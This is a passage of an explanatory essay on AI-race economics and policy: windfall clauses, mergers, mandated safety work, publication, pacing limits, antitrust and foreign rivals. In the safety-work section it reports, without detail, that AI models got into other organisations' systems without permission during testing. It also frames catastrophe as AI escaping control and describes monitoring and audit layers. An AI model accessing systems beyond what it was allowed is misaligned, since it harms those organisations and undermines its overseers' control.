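(The probabilities match because, when ℓ is 0, the cumulative hazard depends on the prize, the cost and the danger only through λV/c.)

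All four changes reduce danger equally, but the tax and the smaller prize also reduce waste, while the other two increase it. That extra waste is a weak reason to oppose those two if a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm to outsiders. Each change then lowers the expected harm by about 620 units, roughly a hundred times the 6 units of extra waste.

In practice, a tax on computing power would also make safety research more expensive. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, such a tax makes the race more dangerous if θ is below α/β. That would be a reason to exempt computing power used for safety research, if inspectors could distinguish it from computing power used for other purposes.

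### Promising to share the winnings

Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise in advance to give away a large part of any extremely large profits. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020, mainly so that more people would share in the gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that the clause could also make a race safer.

They add the clause to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams give up safety for speed. In that model, enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. The winner now donates a share τ of the prize. Teams may value donated money less than money they keep, and d measures this loss of value. It ranges from 0, where a donated dollar is as good to them as a dollar of profit, to 1, where a donated dollar is worth nothing to them.

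1. If there is no disaster, the winner keeps 1 − τ of the prize and gets τ(1 − d) from seeing the donations made. The total is 1 − τd.
2. A loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) from the part the winner keeps, and the same τ(1 − d) from the donations.
3. The difference between winning and losing is therefore (1 − τ)e instead of e.
4. As a share of what the winner gets, the difference is e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd). The firms behave as they would in the original race with this lower level of enmity.

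Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, and enmity and µ are both 1. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is 67 percent and each firm's expected payoff is about 0.17, where a safe win is worth 1. If they pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, the risk falls to 45 percent and the expected payoff rises to 0.36. If they pledge all of it, neither gains by cutting corners, so the risk falls to zero and the expected payoff rises to 0.8.

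Firms in this example would pledge everything if they valued the donations at more than a sixth of the prize. With ten firms, valuing them at 1 percent of the prize would be enough, because the race without a clause is so likely to end in disaster. This is why Bova and colleagues find that firms are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous.

No firm would want to be the only one to sign, so the clause would take effect only once every competitor had joined. A firm might also regret signing if it later turned out to be far ahead. In the two-firm example with everything pledged, that happens only 4 percent of the time, when the lead is more than 80 percent of the largest possible lead.

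A harder problem is that the winner might become powerful enough to ignore the courts. If its rivals expected that, they would race as if they had never signed an agreement.

The model doesn't include spending, but in the Tullock contest a smaller prize reduces waste as well as danger, so the clause is attractive on both measures. However, smaller winnings also weaken the incentive to do useful research.

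### Having fewer teams

Merging ten teams into five in the same Tullock contest lowers total effort from 76 to 68 and the risk of catastrophe from 14.1 to 12.6 percent. If only the winner's effort is dangerous, the merger still lowers total effort, from about 87 to 75, but raises the risk from 1.7 to 2.9 percent. With a fixed pool of resources, as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a merger lowers the risk without changing the total.

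Mergers also give the surviving firms more power to raise prices, which harms customers and speeds up the race by making winning more valuable. If merging ten teams into five raised the value of the prize from 100 to just 115, the risk in the first example would return to 14.1 percent.

Officials have tended to welcome a larger number of labs. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes Ryan Baasch of the White House's National Economic Council: "We're blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs." He was pleased that one lab's model overtakes another's on some benchmark every week. Such frequent overtaking is good for customers, but someone worried about danger could take it as evidence that the labs are racing.

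### Requiring more safety work

In Gan's model, requiring every lab to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, even though the labs race faster. Raising the share to only 10 percent lowers the chance to 67.5 percent. Combining the 25 percent requirement with a common rule on speed lowers it to 4.1 percent. The 12-month delay described earlier lowers it to 47 percent with no extra safety work, more than the 25 percent requirement does alone.

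Better safety research has a similar effect. If the labs learned a quarter more from each month of safety research, the risk of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent at the old pace. But the labs would respond by raising the share of compute they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

This response is probably stronger in the model than it would be in practice. At a safety share of 25 percent, the model's labs leave no compute for customers, but they lose no revenue because serving customers earns them nothing in the model. A real lab that did this would lose most of its revenue.

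Requiring safety work could therefore reduce danger but increase waste. Capability research rises by half under the requirement, and if the labs are duplicating one another's work, they will duplicate more of it. The requirement would look like a failure if judged only by wasted research, even though it lowers the risk by more than 20 percentage points.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a policy of this kind. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on September 29, 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

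- controls inside each company that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

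Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not limit speed and each lab gains as much as before from getting ahead. Making the four layers legally compulsory would still let each lab choose its own pace.

The audits could still be useful. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing. If auditors kept failures like these from growing into something worse, each unit of effort would be less dangerous, as in the last row of the table above. Gan's model puts a limit on what extra safety work can achieve, but it doesn't measure how well audits work.

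### One careful lab

A lab worried about the race could slow down alone. Gan tests this by having one of three labs cut its capability research from 50 percent of compute to 0.06 percent, the level that would be best for all three jointly. The other two cut theirs only to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

Milder restraint is proportionally about as effective. The risk falls to 68 percent if one lab cuts research to 10 percent, and to 52 percent if a rule holds all three labs to that level.

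If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals might not slow down too. They do so only if the prize is more than N(N−2) times the business that each lab keeps if it loses, where N is the number of labs. The prize must be more than 3 times that business with three labs, and more than 8 times with four. If the prize is smaller than that, the rivals speed up slightly.

These results give some support to the case for a lab slowing down alone, since an 18-point fall in the risk of catastrophe would greatly benefit outsiders. But the lab would give up most of its chance of winning and have a strong incentive to speed up again.

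### Publishing every finding

Gan finds that labs would slow down by themselves if all of them published their capability findings completely and at once. They would then all have the same knowledge, so no lab could get ahead, and speed would no longer help a lab win the prize.

Publishing also removes the hazard externality. With three labs and private findings, a lab that does more research gets the full benefit of finishing sooner but bears only a third of the danger. When findings are public, each lab supplies a third of the common effort, so one lab's extra research brings everyone's arrival forward by only a third as much. The lab's benefit then shrinks in the same proportion as the danger it counts. It therefore weighs the two as it would under a common rule, and the chance of catastrophe falls to the same 6 percent.

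Publication would also reduce waste, since no lab would have to rediscover what another already knew. But actual releases fall well short of what the result requires. Labs publish late, and a lab that held back its findings for six months could keep a six-month lead, which in the main example multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.6. Labs also keep some research private, which restores the contest between them.

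The model leaves out foreign rivals, who can also read public findings. A government could try to limit publication to domestic labs, but it would then have to prevent leaks. Gan also treats the danger as AI systems escaping control, not people misusing them. If a published method helps someone build a weapon, publishing looks much less attractive.

### Limiting speed

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress should slow because spending more on preventing harm is no longer enough. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slower pace.

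*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the five principles for legislation in Amodei's second, more detailed essay on the subject. Three call for risk assessments, for testing and auditing, and for evaluators who work inside the labs with the same access as employees. These go further than the accord but, like it, let each lab set its own speed. The other two would change the pace through a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and a broader effort to pace the frontier. All five were still proposals in early December 2026.

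In the Tullock contest, a binding limit on effort could cut both waste and danger by nearly half. If a rule stops each of ten teams from spending more than 4, total effort falls from 76 to 40 and the risk of catastrophe from 14.1 to 7.7 percent. Each team still has a one in ten chance of winning, and its expected payoff rises from about 1 to 5.

Like the two raffle players, the teams would gain from a limit even if their work were harmless. With λ at 0, the limit would raise each team's expected payoff from 1 to 6. A lab's support for a common limit is therefore weak evidence that the lab believes the danger is real.

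### Antitrust law

Competition authorities usually treat an agreement among rivals to do less as harmful to customers. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", Law360 reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026), Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, says that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He fears that the regulations would keep newcomers out and the exemption would let existing firms stop competing. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. A lawsuit described in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,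 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) already claims that the four companies coordinated to slow development and may have harmed their paying subscribers.

The suspicion is reasonable, because the teams in the example gain so much from a limit on harmless work. But a broad exemption may not be necessary. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which some joint research ventures and standards are judged on their overall effects, and thinks the law could treat limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. Whether the law should do so was still in dispute in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a coordinated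 slowdown needs special protection.

A better answer to Ferguson is for the government to set the limit, so the companies don't have to agree among themselves. A limit could still protect the leading firms if it also held back newcomers, but it doesn't have to hold them back. In the pacing strategy of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that has fallen behind develops at full speed while the leader waits.

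### Cheating and rivals abroad

A shared spending limit makes cheating more tempting. If nine of the ten teams keep to a limit of 4, the tenth does best by secretly spending about 19. That gives it a 35 percent chance of winning and raises its expected payoff from about 5 to 12. The risk of catastrophe rises from 7.7 to 10.4 percent, which is still lower than with no limit.

An enforceable rule would need inspectors or penalties, and earlier sections described how slow detection and distrust can undo restraint. Evaluators inside the labs could help with enforcement. A limit on the share of compute used for capability research would be harder to check than a limit on total compute, because a lab could disguise research as work for customers. But a limit on total compute would also restrict safety research and useful services.

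Foreign rivals are a more serious problem, because a national law doesn't bind them. Suppose a tax doubles the cost of effort for only five of the ten teams. Those five drop out, since their first unit of effort would be worth about 1.3 and cost 2. The other five exert 68 units in total and the risk is 12.6 percent, so the tax achieves only a quarter of the reduction it would if all ten paid it. It also raises no revenue and leaves the prize to the untaxed teams. This is close to what Bessent fears would happen if the United States paused and China did not.

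The example assumes that the teams are equally capable and that everyone's effort is equally dangerous. If the danger comes mainly from the most advanced systems, a leading country that adopts the limit can lower the risk by slowing down until its rivals catch up. After that, it would need an agreement with them. It has more time to negotiate one if its lead is large and its labs' findings aren't leaking abroad.
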